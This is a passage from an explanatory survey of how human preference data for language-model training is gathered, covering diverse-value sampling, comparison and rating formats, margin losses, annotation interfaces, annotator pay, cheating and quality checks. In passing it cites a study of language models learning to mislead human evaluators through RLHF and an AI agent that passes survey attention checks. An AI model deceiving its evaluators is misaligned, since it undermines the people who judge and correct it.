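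They focused on two scales from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize autonomy and diversity. A secular-rational or self-expressive choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival one 0. Each person's position on a scale was the average of their scores. People varied widely within each of the five countries, but the countries looked much alike.

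Next, 21 language models answered the same requests 20 times each, and GPT-4o placed their answers on the two scales. In English, nearly all the models scored toward the secular and self-expressive ends. Only 41% of the people matched or exceeded the lowest model score on each scale.

The 59% figure leaves out every case in which a participant chose the default Llama answer, so it doesn't mean that people rejected 59% of the models' answers. Participants chose the default 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India, well above the 25% expected by chance. When the researchers included those choices, people's scores moved toward self-expression, although many still leaned toward survival values. The default was popular, but many people wanted a different answer at least sometimes.

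Ordinary sampling rarely gave people the option of a traditional or survival answer. On average across models, only 15% of sets of four responses sampled at a temperature of 1 contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained a survival one. Raising the temperature from zero to 1 did not steadily increase the variety of values expressed. Sampling more responses would be inefficient. If 15% of sets contain a traditional answer, each response has about a 4% chance of being one, because 1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15. For 60% of sets to contain one, each set would need about 23 independent responses, and more if some prompts almost never produce one.

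The researchers instead asked a model for all four at once, with a prompt that began "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage of traditional values rose to 60%, and of survival values to 53%. When a user wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", four ordinary samples from GPT-4o all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. With the new prompt, one response suggested trying the task for five minutes, and another said life isn't all about productivity.

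To find out whether this affects training, Zhang and colleagues took prompts from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset, and gave them three sets of candidates. A GPT-4o judge chose the response closest to a target value, and the researchers trained two Llama models on its choices. These are the 8B model's win rates against its original version after fine-tuning and DPO, where 50% means no change:

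| Target value | Ordinary samples from one model | Ordinary samples from 21 models | Diverse responses from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

The model learned little from ordinary samples, even when they came from 21 models. One reason is that when the candidates expressed the same values, the researchers chose the preferred one at random. Diverse responses also gave better results with the other training methods and the larger model. The one exception was when the researchers used examples in the 8B model's prompt to steer it toward survival values, where diverse responses did slightly worse than samples from 21 models.

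The same judge labeled the data and graded the results, so the experiment fairly tests whether a model can learn a given preference from the candidates, but it does not show that people would like the trained model better. In a check against 120 comparisons labeled by hand, the judge's accuracy was 86% on the traditional scale and 78% on the survival scale. As the researchers acknowledge, the case against ordinary sampling is stronger than the case for the new prompt. Ordinary sampling's failure on two such broad scales is a serious weakness, but the new prompt's success on them does not show that it would reveal preferences about narrower matters such as humor or risk.

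Zhang and colleagues then used the method to collect Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Each comparison is a choice among four responses, so it can yield three preference pairs, for a total of about 700,000. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers study how people disagree about responses to the same prompt. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the responses. In the first turn of each conversation, one of the four was its default answer, and the other three came from the request for diverse values.

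Those three are only loosely on-policy, because Llama would seldom write them without being asked. This makes them useful for finding out what people want, but less informative about the small differences between a model's usual answers. A lab that needs both kinds of information can mix ordinary and diverse candidates and check the mixture before paying annotators. For example, Movva and colleagues' software finds the main differences within pairs without any labels.

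## Comparison formats, rating scales and interfaces

An annotator who prefers a goldfish poem in couplets to a looser one could select it, score each poem out of 5, or rewrite a weak line. Each format records different information, and training often uses only part of it.

| Format | What it records | What training usually uses |
|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | Which of two responses is better | One preference pair |
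| Ranking | An order for several responses | Every pair in the ranking except ties |
| Graded preference | Which response is better, and by how much | One pair, sometimes with its strength |
| Absolute score | How good each response is on a fixed scale | The scores, or pairs made from them |
| Attribute scores | Separate scores for qualities such as correctness and verbosity | Sometimes the scores; often nothing |
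| Written reason | Why the annotator chose a response | Often nothing |
| Edit | An improved version of a response | Pairs in which the edited version wins |

### Choosing and ranking

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta chose binary comparisons mainly to cover as many different prompts as possible. Public chat apps often ask only for a thumbs up or down on a single response. These labels don't form preference pairs, but Lambert notes that some training methods can use them directly.

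For InstructGPT, OpenAI had annotators rank responses, which gave it more comparisons for each prompt they read. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the longest rankings, of nine responses, gave 36 each.

Ranking nine responses produces 36 pairs, but these contain less information than 36 separate choices, because if A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking holds about 18.5 bits of information, while 36 independent choices could hold 36. A ranking also can't record an annotator's circular preferences.

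OpenAI encouraged annotators to mark responses of similar quality as tied, then dropped the tied pairs from training. If an annotator sorts nine responses into three groups of three, 9 of the 36 pairs are ties and 27 remain. Ouyang and colleagues averaged the loss over each prompt's pairs, so that a prompt with nine responses counted no more than one with four. They also saved computation by scoring each response once with the reward model and reusing the score in every pair.

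Many labs also ask annotators how strong their preference is. Llama 2's annotators chose from four levels, ranging from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Anthropic's 2022 scale had an even number of points, eight, so it had no middle option for a tie.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used a scale with three strengths of preference in each direction and a separate option for when neither response was valid. It had no tie option, so that annotators would have to choose a side and look for small differences. Annotators still picked opposite sides so often that the average preference rounded to zero for 22% of samples, which NVIDIA excluded from training. Without a tie option, it is hard to tell whether these annotators really disagreed or were indifferent and picked a side because they had to.

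### Training on the strength of a preference

Labs usually reduce a graded preference to a plain win or loss before training. For Llama 2, Meta kept the strength by adding a margin, m, to the reward model's loss:

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b − m)))]

Here a is the chosen response's score and b is the rejected one's. The value of m increases with the strength of the stated preference, so the scores must be further apart to give the same loss. Wang and colleagues compared this loss with a scaled loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss by m.

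In the goldfish example, the couplets scored 1.2 and the other poem 0.4, a gap of 0.8. With HelpSteer2's values for m, the size of the update depends on the annotator's answer as follows:

| Annotator's answer | m | Loss with margin | Update with margin | Update with scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength ignored | None | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Better | 2 | 1.46 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
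| Much better | 3 | 2.31 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The two methods differ more when the scores are far apart. If the gap is already 5 and the annotator says "much better", the update is 0.12 with the margin and 0.02 with the scaled loss.

Meta found that the margin made its helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially when the two responses clearly differed, but a large margin split the scores into two clusters. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less with more data.

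Wang and colleagues tested the losses on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. The ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the scaled loss scored 92.7. However, the extra information had almost no effect on the finished chat model. Models trained with the DPO versions of the ordinary, margin and scaled losses scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a test in which an AI judge grades answers to difficult prompts.

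Annotators' ratings of how much better one response is than the other still provide some information about a pair. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 81% of the helpfulness pairs they marked "significantly better", but on only 55% of those marked "negligibly better / unsure".

### One scale, two vendors

Strength labels are hard to combine when groups of annotators use the scale differently, as Scale AI's and Translated's annotators seem to have done for HelpSteer3. Wang and colleagues suggested that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, or that Translated's multilingual prompts may have been easier.

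NVIDIA's data contains a counterexample to each explanation. Scale AI also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2, yet their preferences clustered around zero, as Translated's did. HelpSteer3's code prompts came from the same ShareGPT collection as the multilingual ones, yet preferences on the code prompts clustered around "better" in both directions. Scale AI may have changed its annotator training between the projects, or code responses may vary more in quality than other responses. Giving both vendors the same few hundred response pairs would show how much of the difference comes from the annotators.

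The cause affects how a lab should use the labels. If one vendor's "slightly better" means the same as another's "better", the margin loss in the goldfish example would produce an update of 0.55 for the first vendor's label and 0.77 for the second's. A lab that kept only pairs marked "better" or stronger, as Meta did for Llama 3, would also discard more of the multilingual data.

### Inferring strength from response time

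One solution is to compare preference strength only within a single annotator's work. Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank to do this with any clue to strength, including response time, since people often decide faster when they have a strong preference.

Suppose an annotator makes three comparisons in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds. ResponseRank puts them in order from fastest to slowest and adds an imaginary comparison with a score gap of zero at the end. It then trains the reward model to make this order likely. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the gaps between the chosen and rejected responses' scores, then

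P(order) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + 1) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + 1) × exp(s₃) / (exp(s₃) + 1)

Gaps of 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5, from the fastest decision to the slowest, give the order a probability of 16%. Reversing the gaps lowers the probability to 4%, so training favors larger gaps for faster decisions. The last factor in the probability is the Bradley-Terry formula, so with only one comparison the method is the same as ordinary training.

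With simulated response times, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as much data as an ordinary reward model to perform equally well. With real times from the MultiPref dataset, it performed poorly. MultiPref's annotators also had to rate several qualities and give reasons, so their times probably reflected how long the form took as well as how hard the choice was.

Ranking pairs by how much four annotators agreed raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points over ordinary training. Using the annotators' own statements of how strong their preferences were added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Agreement seems to be the better measure, but it requires several judgments per pair, while asking one person how strong their preference is takes very little extra work.

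### Scores, reasons and edits

Annotators can give each response an absolute score instead of comparing responses. A lab can then train a reward model to predict the score by minimizing the squared error. These predictions have a fixed meaning, so the lab can use them to keep only responses above, say, 3 out of 4. The lab can't do this with Bradley-Terry scores, because only the differences between them have meaning. One of Wang and colleagues' Bradley-Terry reward models, for example, gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7.

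Scores on a short scale miss small differences. In HelpSteer2, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

A single score also doesn't show why a response is good or bad, so in some interfaces annotators assess separate attributes. InstructGPT's annotators gave each response an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes/no questions, such as whether it gave harmful advice, before ranking the responses. For mathematics, annotators in some interfaces assess each step of a solution.

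Meta recorded whether each response in its Llama 2 safety comparisons was safe. In 35% of the pairs, both responses were unsafe, so the chosen one was too, which a comparison alone would not have revealed. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes an interface that separates firm requirements from taste. Annotators first score each response for factual support, safety and format, then compare the responses overall.

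Training on more attributes does not necessarily make a reward model better. Wang and colleagues' model scored 93.0 on RewardBench when they trained it on helpfulness alone, and 92.4 when they trained it on all five HelpSteer2 attributes.

Written reasons did not help them either. They trained a model to write an annotator's reason and then a verdict, and it scored 88.1, against 90.0 for a model that gave only the verdict. The dataset was small and the reasons had no fixed structure, so this is weak evidence against reasons in general. Reasons can also help to check the labels. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about what AI agents should keep private, researchers set a minimum length for reasons and used an AI model to flag vague ones.

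Reasons are more precise when annotators attach them to particular passages. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators highlighted parts of both responses and explained each highlight before choosing. An edit also shows what the annotator would have preferred. Llama 3's preference data ranks the edited response above the chosen one and the chosen one above the rejected one, so a prompt with all three gives three preference pairs.

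### Experiments on the format

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether ratings and comparisons lead to the same preferences. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model. One group of 13 rated each response on its own, on a scale of 1 to 7, and another group of 13 picked the better response in each pair or called the two equal. For the ratings, the researchers counted the higher-rated response in each pair as the winner.

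The two formats gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs. Chance alone would have produced 33% agreement, given how often each group used each option, so kappa is just 0.11. But most of the conflicts involved a tie in one format and a winner in the other. The formats produced opposite winners for 14.2% of pairs.

People using the same format also disagreed. Bansal and colleagues checked one annotator's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side chose a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same scoring rule, ratings and comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the second combines several people's labels on both sides, which should remove some noise. Still, much of the apparent conflict between formats could be ordinary disagreement between people, especially since different people used each format.

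Bansal and colleagues also trained reward models on ratings and on comparisons, using labels from GPT-3.5 instead of people, and used each model to select the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results by comparison, responses selected by the comparison-trained model beat a reference model's 45.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for the rating-trained model and 33.9% with no selection. When people judged by rating, the comparison-trained model gained 4.3 points over no selection and the rating-trained model gained 5.0.

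The researchers concluded that an evaluation favors the format used in training, but only one of the two evaluations supports this. Comparison training did better in that evaluation. In the other, the formats differed by 0.7 points on 553 prompts, which is well within chance.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, removed one of these problems by having the same people use both formats. For 720 pairs from Anthropic's 2022 data, 33 graduate students rated the responses individually and compared them at a separate time, with two students judging each item. The students agreed about equally well in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for single ratings and 0.43 for graded comparisons. This is evidence against the common belief that comparisons are more reliable.

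The same student's ratings and comparisons agreed 60% of the time and gave opposite winners 12% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev think the two formats may measure different things. But no student repeated the same format, so some of the changes could be students giving a different answer the second time. The items that caused the most disagreement also differed between formats, but with only two students per item, one careless answer could make an item look ambiguous.

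HelpSteer2 compares reward models trained on ratings with those trained on preferences. Its annotators rated both responses and then chose between them, so Wang and colleagues could train on either format using the same material. The best ratings model scored 93.0 on RewardBench and the best preference model trained from scratch scored 92.7, a difference too small to matter. Training on ratings and then on preferences raised the score to 93.7, which suggests that each format provides some information that the other doesn't.

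Annotators gave their ratings just before their preferences, so the ratings probably influenced the preferences. The result therefore doesn't show that a lab could collect either ratings or preferences alone and do equally well. RewardBench also has flaws, and Wang and colleagues later stopped using it, partly because the formatting of its mathematical answers could reveal which were correct.

### What annotators see on the screen

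The order of two responses can affect which one annotators choose. HelpSteer2's annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of samples and the first in 36.5%, but better models may have written more of the second responses. Dsouza and Kovatchev could check for a difference in quality because their students also rated responses individually. The students preferred the first response more often, but they also gave those responses higher ratings when they saw them alone, so the cause was probably quality rather than position.

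AI judges can be much more sensitive to order. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the older model GPT-4o-mini favored the response shown first on 21 of 29 questions.

The usual remedy is to randomize the order, as OpenAI's researchers did for evaluations in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). This stops the effect from favoring one model, but individual labels still contain it. A lab can also estimate the effect. *DIAL* (2026), a study of AI judges, notes that the Bradley-Terry model can include a term for display order:

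P(first wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + c)))

A positive c favors the first position and a negative c the second. If order caused all of HelpSteer2's gap, c would be about −0.13. The couplets would then win 66% of the time in the first position and 72% in the second, instead of 69% in both.

Annotators see a Markdown table as a neat table if the interface renders Markdown, and as text cluttered with vertical bars if it doesn't. NVIDIA asked its vendor to render Markdown for HelpSteer2 because its guidelines told annotators to prefer well-formatted responses.

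Annotators often prefer longer responses, but Bansal and colleagues found no sign of this. Preferred and rejected responses in their data both averaged 49.5 words, and a result from such short responses may not apply to answers of several pages. Lambert warns that the beginning of a response can influence the choice too much. An interface that makes annotators scroll to read the rest could make this worse. Users may also think a model is less intelligent if it replies too quickly.

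Researchers often hide where a response came from so that a name or reputation does not influence annotators' choices. Meta labeled the responses "Model A" and "Model B" in its Llama 2 evaluations. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), which compared AI answers with real ones from online platforms, hid authors' names, dates and vote counts. Neither project measured how much seeing this information would have changed annotators' choices.

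Access to outside information can change a label completely, as in the earlier example about presidential elections. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA encouraged annotators to search the web but banned language-model tools. Without that ban, some of the preferences recorded as human could have come from a model.

The annotation interface in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* shows reference notes and the model's own analysis of what the user wanted. The notes help annotators check facts, but the analysis could lead them to accept the model's reading of an ambiguous request.

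PrivacyAlign reduced this risk by showing annotators an AI-written comparison only after they had submitted their labels, preference and reason. They could then revise their answers if they had missed something. A lab that saves both versions of the answers can measure how often annotators change them after seeing the comparison, and check whether the changes are corrections.

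## Pay, fatigue, cheating and quality checks

An annotator who skims two responses and clicks on one leaves the same record as someone who checks every fact. Labs and vendors try to make careful work worthwhile through pay, and they run checks to catch annotators who are careless.

### What each way of paying rewards

The earlier cost estimate assumed 10 minutes per comparison at $30 an hour, or $5 each. The table shows what a careful annotator who takes 10 minutes and a hasty one who takes 3 would earn in an hour under four pay arrangements. The bonus figures assume that the careful annotator matches the majority 80% of the time and the hasty one 65%.

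| Arrangement | Careful annotator | Hasty annotator |
|---|---|---|
| $30 an hour | $30 | $30 |
| $5 per comparison | $30 | $100 |
| $3 per comparison, plus $2 for matching the majority | $27.60 | $86 |
| $30 an hour, for at most 5 minutes per comparison | $15 | $30 |

Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, but it doesn't reward care, and slow annotators cost the lab more per label. Under pay per comparison, the hasty annotator earns more than three times as much as the careful one. The bonus barely narrows this gap because the hasty annotator makes so many more comparisons. The bonus would work better on top of an hourly wage.

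Bonuses for agreeing with other annotators can also discourage honest answers. An annotator who prefers response A but expects 70% of the others to choose response B has a better chance of a bonus by choosing B. If the annotator does so, the lab records a guess about other people's opinions as the annotator's own preference.

A time limit can make hourly pay resemble pay per task. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the US tech workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, a worker at the vendor Telus describes getting five minutes' pay for a ten-minute video review. A former worker at Outlier, Scale AI's platform, describes tasks that expired after an hour and then paid nothing. At $30 an hour, an annotator would earn $29.50 for submitting such a task after 59 minutes and nothing for finishing it after 61. An annotator near the deadline therefore earns more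 by guessing than by finishing a careful answer late.

### Working conditions in 2025 and 2026

The union and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Some 26% of respondents spent more than eight hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents received pay for such time. Eight unpaid hours a week would lower the median worker's effective wage to about $11.76 an hour. About a quarter of respondents received no pay for training, and 53% received none for qualification tests.

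More than half of the workers with target times said the targets were often too short for accurate work. Almost half of all respondents said that, several times a week or more, they received tasks they had not been adequately trained for.

The organizers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to take part. The survey also included content moderators and search raters, whose work differs from comparing chatbot responses. It shows that these conditions exist at several vendors, but not how common they are among annotators who supply preference data.

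In *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, the sociologist Casilli (2025) reposted a Guardian investigation based on interviews with 10 current and former workers at GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google. One said they chose the better of two responses using guidelines that changed too quickly to apply consistently. Pay started at $16 an hour for general raters and $21 for "super raters", some of whom had specialist knowledge.

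Another rater said her time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15, for responses of about 500 words each. If she had to compare two of these, reading both once would take about five minutes, so the change would have cut the time left for checking facts and deciding from 25 minutes to 10. Particle News' *GlobalLogic cuts over 200 AI raters on Google projects*, a summary of a WIRED report, mentions limits of about five minutes, which would leave no time to check responses of that length. It also reports higher pay, at $28 to $32 an hour for GlobalLogic's own employees and $18 to $22 for people hired through agencies.

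Google told the Guardian that the ratings help measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, careless ratings would distort its evaluations rather than its training data. According to Particle News, Google also said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for working conditions. GlobalLogic declined to comment to the Guardian.

Specialists at Mercor can earn much more, but the work can be unstable. Bianet reports rates of $150 an hour and higher across the specialist industry. For *You Could Be Next*, a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 people who produce training data. Nearly all said that as projects went on, requirements grew while the time allowed and the pay shrank.

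Mercor tracked some workers with Insightful, a program that records activity on a worker's computer. The program could classify time as "unproductive", which Mercor could deduct from their pay. If workers did not type for a few minutes, it prompted them to say whether they were working. That check is a poor fit for comparisons, which are mostly reading. Insightful says that Mercor connected the program to its billing and monitoring systems. Companies told Dzieza that they need such software to record hours accurately and prevent cheating.

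The records can still understate working time. One worker turned Insightful off while reading instructions, and kept working unpaid after reaching the target time. If many people do this, managers will see tasks finished on time and may conclude the target is reasonable, or even too generous.

Projects can also close suddenly. Wilkins, in *AI Companies Are Treating Their Workers Like Human Garbage*, relays a Business Insider report that Mercor ended Musen, a project for Meta that had employed about 5,000 people at its peak. Mercor then offered workers a similar project at $16 an hour instead of $21, saying the work would be steadier and allow more hours. According to Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, Mercor called the information inaccurate without saying which details were wrong, and stressed that its work is temporary and project-based. Dzieza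 describes Musen as tagging Instagram videos, so it did not produce preference pairs, but a lab buying comparisons from the same vendor could also lose trained annotators this way.

### What experiments have measured

These accounts give reasons to expect worse labels but do not measure how much worse. The main experiments on pay, speed and fatigue used other online tasks, most of which take much less time than comparing two chatbot responses.

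Higher pay alone may increase how much work people do without improving its quality. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Mason and Watts had workers on Mechanical Turk put images in order and solve word puzzles. People who earned more per task completed more tasks, but no more accurately. The payment method did affect quality. Workers did better on the puzzles, for less money, when they had to meet a quota to earn anything than when they earned a little for each word they found.

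*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) found that bonuses for quality helped with some tasks but not others. The bonuses worked when they were large enough for workers to notice and when more effort could improve the result, as in proofreading. By this reasoning, a bonus could encourage an annotator to look up a date but would not help one who cannot follow a proof.

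Speed is less harmful when the mistakes it causes are random. In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* (2016), Krishna and colleagues showed workers items so quickly that they were bound to make mistakes, then corrected the mistakes using several people's responses and reaction times. This often made labeling about ten times faster. The method worked for simple judgments, such as whether a picture contains a dog. It would not help with a false claim on the second page of a response if none of the annotators had time to read that far, because they would all miss it.

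The best evidence on long-term fatigue is *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata et al., 2017), which analyzed nine million annotations from Mechanical Turk and found that workers' quality stayed very stable over weeks or months. But these workers could stop when they liked, and tired ones may have done so. The finding may not apply to people who have less freedom to rest, such as those who must accept tasks at 11 p.m. or lose their place on a project.

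Labels can also depend on the order of the items. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck et al., 2024) found that people's judgments of offensive language in tweets changed with the tweets' position in the sequence. This could be due to fatigue or to comparison with earlier tweets, since a mild insult may seem harmless after several vicious ones. A lab can randomize the sequence for each annotator, just as it can randomize the order of two responses on the screen.

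A lab could test how time pressure affects preference data by randomly assigning each annotator either 5 or 15 minutes per pair. It could include pairs with known factual errors and compare how many each group missed. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) worked under time limits, but the experiment mainly tested the effects of training the model.

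### Cheating

The simplest way to cheat is to click at random. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a contractor who had worked for several AI companies said they sometimes did this and sometimes chose the worst response on purpose. The contractor doubted that it mattered much, since hundreds of others rated responses too.

Suppose careful annotators choose the better response 80% of the time. If 10% of the labels are random, overall accuracy falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 77%. If 10% come from people who reverse their real judgment, it falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. Deliberate reversal therefore does twice as much damage as random clicking, but it is easier to detect because people who do it agree with other annotators less often than chance would predict.

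Sharing an account gets around a vendor's screening test. Someone with a chemistry degree can pass the test and then let an untested friend do the labeling. Fake accounts undermine checks that measure agreement between labelers. If one person judges the same pair from three accounts, that person's opinion looks to the lab like agreement among three people.

Annotators can also ask a chatbot to do the work. In the best-known early study of this, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a model when asked to summarize medical abstracts. They based the estimate on recorded keystrokes and a classifier for AI-written text. A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated about 30% when workers received no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to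 use AI and making copying harder cut this by about half.

Those workers had to write text, which gave them more reason to use a chatbot than a single click would, but the text also helped the researchers catch those who did. A click on "Response 1" looks the same whether a person or a chatbot chose it. Requiring written reasons, such as the 10 to 50 words in HelpSteer3, gives reviewers something to examine.

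Cox reported that some of OpenAI's contractors were using AI to do their work by September 2026. One contractor said that many people in a workforce of thousands had been caught doing this. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it confirms has done so.

Time pressure can make cheating more tempting. One of the workers Dzieza interviewed had to write requests that a model could not fulfill. When her target time fell from eight hours to five and then three and a half, she turned off Insightful and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for help. This is one person's account, and people with plenty of time cheat too.

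An AI model can now complete an online study without a person reading the questions. Westwood built such an agent for *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), and it passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who are not reading. Following an instruction such as "Select the third option if you are reading this" is therefore no longer good evidence that an annotator is human, although the result doesn't show how many annotators use agents.

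When annotators use AI to make their choices, the lab pays human rates for AI feedback. This is especially hard to detect in comparisons because it can make the data look better. If three annotators ask the same chatbot which response is better, they will usually agree, and any mistake the chatbot makes will appear three times.

According to an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers were not to use AI detection tools because the tools are unreliable. They were to judge the overall pattern of someone's work, and not to tell people why they were under suspicion, in case this helped them hide AI use. Contractors said the signs of AI use included repeated words, many dashes and very fast work.

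Suppose 100 of 1,000 annotators use AI. If reviewers catch 80 of them and wrongly suspect 5% of the other 900, they will flag 125 people, of whom 45 are innocent. Keeping the reasons for a flag secret makes the rules harder to evade, but it leaves the 45 innocent people without a useful way to appeal.

### Checks on annotators

Annotators complete **training** before they start paid labeling. Wang and colleagues report that NVIDIA gave annotators for the original HelpSteer dataset a course and practice assignments, and admitted only those who passed. Training is less useful if it covers only simple cases. In the union survey, only 15% of respondents called their training highly effective. One GlobalLogic worker described a 97% accuracy target based on documents that did not cover many of the responses raters saw.

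For *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI researchers kept training annotators as they worked. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, gave regular feedback and sometimes did the task themselves to compare results. Annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. In an earlier project, annotators had been happy with summaries that the researchers thought were poor. Close contact probably helped fix this, but the researchers also changed other parts of the process. Close contact also favored the researchers' taste, as screening for agreement does.

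**Gold items** test annotators without telling them which answers count toward the test. They work best when an answer is clearly right, as with the response that named the correct winner of Euro 2024. When the choice is partly a matter of taste, they can punish people who judge carefully but side with a minority. Suppose a vendor requires annotators to match the gold label on at least 15 of 20 items:

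| Annotator and items | Chance of matching each label | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Careful annotator, clear items | 95% | Over 99% |
| Careful annotator, items that split careful people 70 to 30 | 70% | 42% |
| Random clicker | 50% | 2% |

The test catches nearly all random clickers in both cases, but on the disputed items it also rejects most careful annotators. Someone who consistently prefers short answers could score even lower if the gold labels favor long ones. After a few rejections, the remaining annotators would agree with each other more, partly because the vendor had removed people with different preferences.

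A vendor can reduce this problem by having several experts label candidate gold items independently and keeping only the ones they all agree on. However, these items are often easy, so passing them does not prove that someone can judge difficult pairs. Annotators may also share the answers, so the vendor has to replace the items regularly.

**Repeated items** test whether an annotator gives the same answer twice. The lab shows a pair again days later, with the responses in the opposite order. Someone who clicks at random will choose the same response about half the time, and someone who always clicks on the left never will. Unlike a gold item, this check does not penalize unusual but consistent taste. But it cannot catch people who are consistently wrong, and careful annotators sometimes change their minds too. Someone with an 80% chance of choosing a particular response each time will repeat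 their answer 68% of the time, and two such people will agree on 68% of pairs.

**Duplicate labeling** means giving the same pair to several people. Stiennon and colleagues usually had one annotator per comparison, but drew about 10% to 20% of annotators' work from a shared pool. This let them compare annotators without paying for several labels on every comparison. They also showed annotators examples of their disagreements to help them improve.

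This check works only if people answer independently. Raters at GlobalLogic had to meet when their ratings differed, according to the Guardian article that Casilli reposted. One rater said that in practice, the more domineering person pushed the other into changing their answers. In the article, Casilli said that such discussions can improve accuracy but that more confident or motivated people may sway the result. A lab can still benefit from discussion if it saves everyone's original answers first.

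Expert audits can catch problems that don't lower agreement between annotators, such as a mistake they all make. For the Polish PLLuM models, Kocoń and colleagues had senior reviewers check samples from every batch for extreme scores, too many ties, signs of fatigue and inconsistent use of the criteria. If annotators skipped too many items, reviewers also considered whether the items were too hard or the workload too heavy.

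The project limited skipping to 5% of rating tasks and 40% of ranking tasks. A limit stops people from skipping all the hard tasks, but someone who reaches it may have to guess. Google went further in December 2024, when it told contractors not to skip prompts just because they lacked the expertise, but to rate the parts they understood and note what they did not know. Those notes are useful only if the lab considers them when using the ratings.

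An audit has to be large enough to find occasional carelessness. If 5% of an annotator's labels are bad, a reviewer who checks 20 of them has only a 64% chance of seeing at least one bad label. The reviewer also has to know the subject. An Outlier worker with business expertise described being marked down by a reviewer who had none, and said that instead of dealing with the worker's appeal, managers advised completing more tasks to raise the average score.

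Removing an annotator prevents more bad labels, but the lab also has to decide what to do with the ones that person already produced. Replacing 2,000 judgments would cost $15,000 at the earlier estimate of $7.50 each, which includes the vendor's charge. The lab can find that person's labels only if it has recorded who made each judgment.

Removal also costs annotators income. In the union survey, 31% had been suspended at some point, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. One Outlier worker lost access for three months and got it back only after a manager stepped in, which suggests that an automated system had made a mistake. A warning and a second test before removal would catch some of these mistakes without letting a persistent cheater continue for long.

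A stricter standard may not make the remaining annotators more careful. Hata and colleagues varied the quality threshold for accepting work. Workers below the threshold tended to leave, while those above it carried on as before, so the threshold mainly changed who did the work.

### How HelpSteer3 filters its labels

Filtering comes last, after annotators have finished. Some filters catch technical faults. For example, Kocoń and colleagues removed duplicate pairs and pairs in which the chosen and rejected responses were identical. Filters based on disagreement need more care, because they can remove a correct judgment that most annotators missed.

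HelpSteer3's annotators gave a negative score if they preferred the first response and a positive score if they preferred the second, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". Suppose five annotators give scores of 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3. NVIDIA's procedure works like this:

1. Remove the whole sample if anyone said that neither response was valid. Nobody did.
2. Keep the three scores that are closest together: 2, 2 and 1.
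3. Remove the sample if those three differ by more than 2 points. They differ by 1, so it stays.
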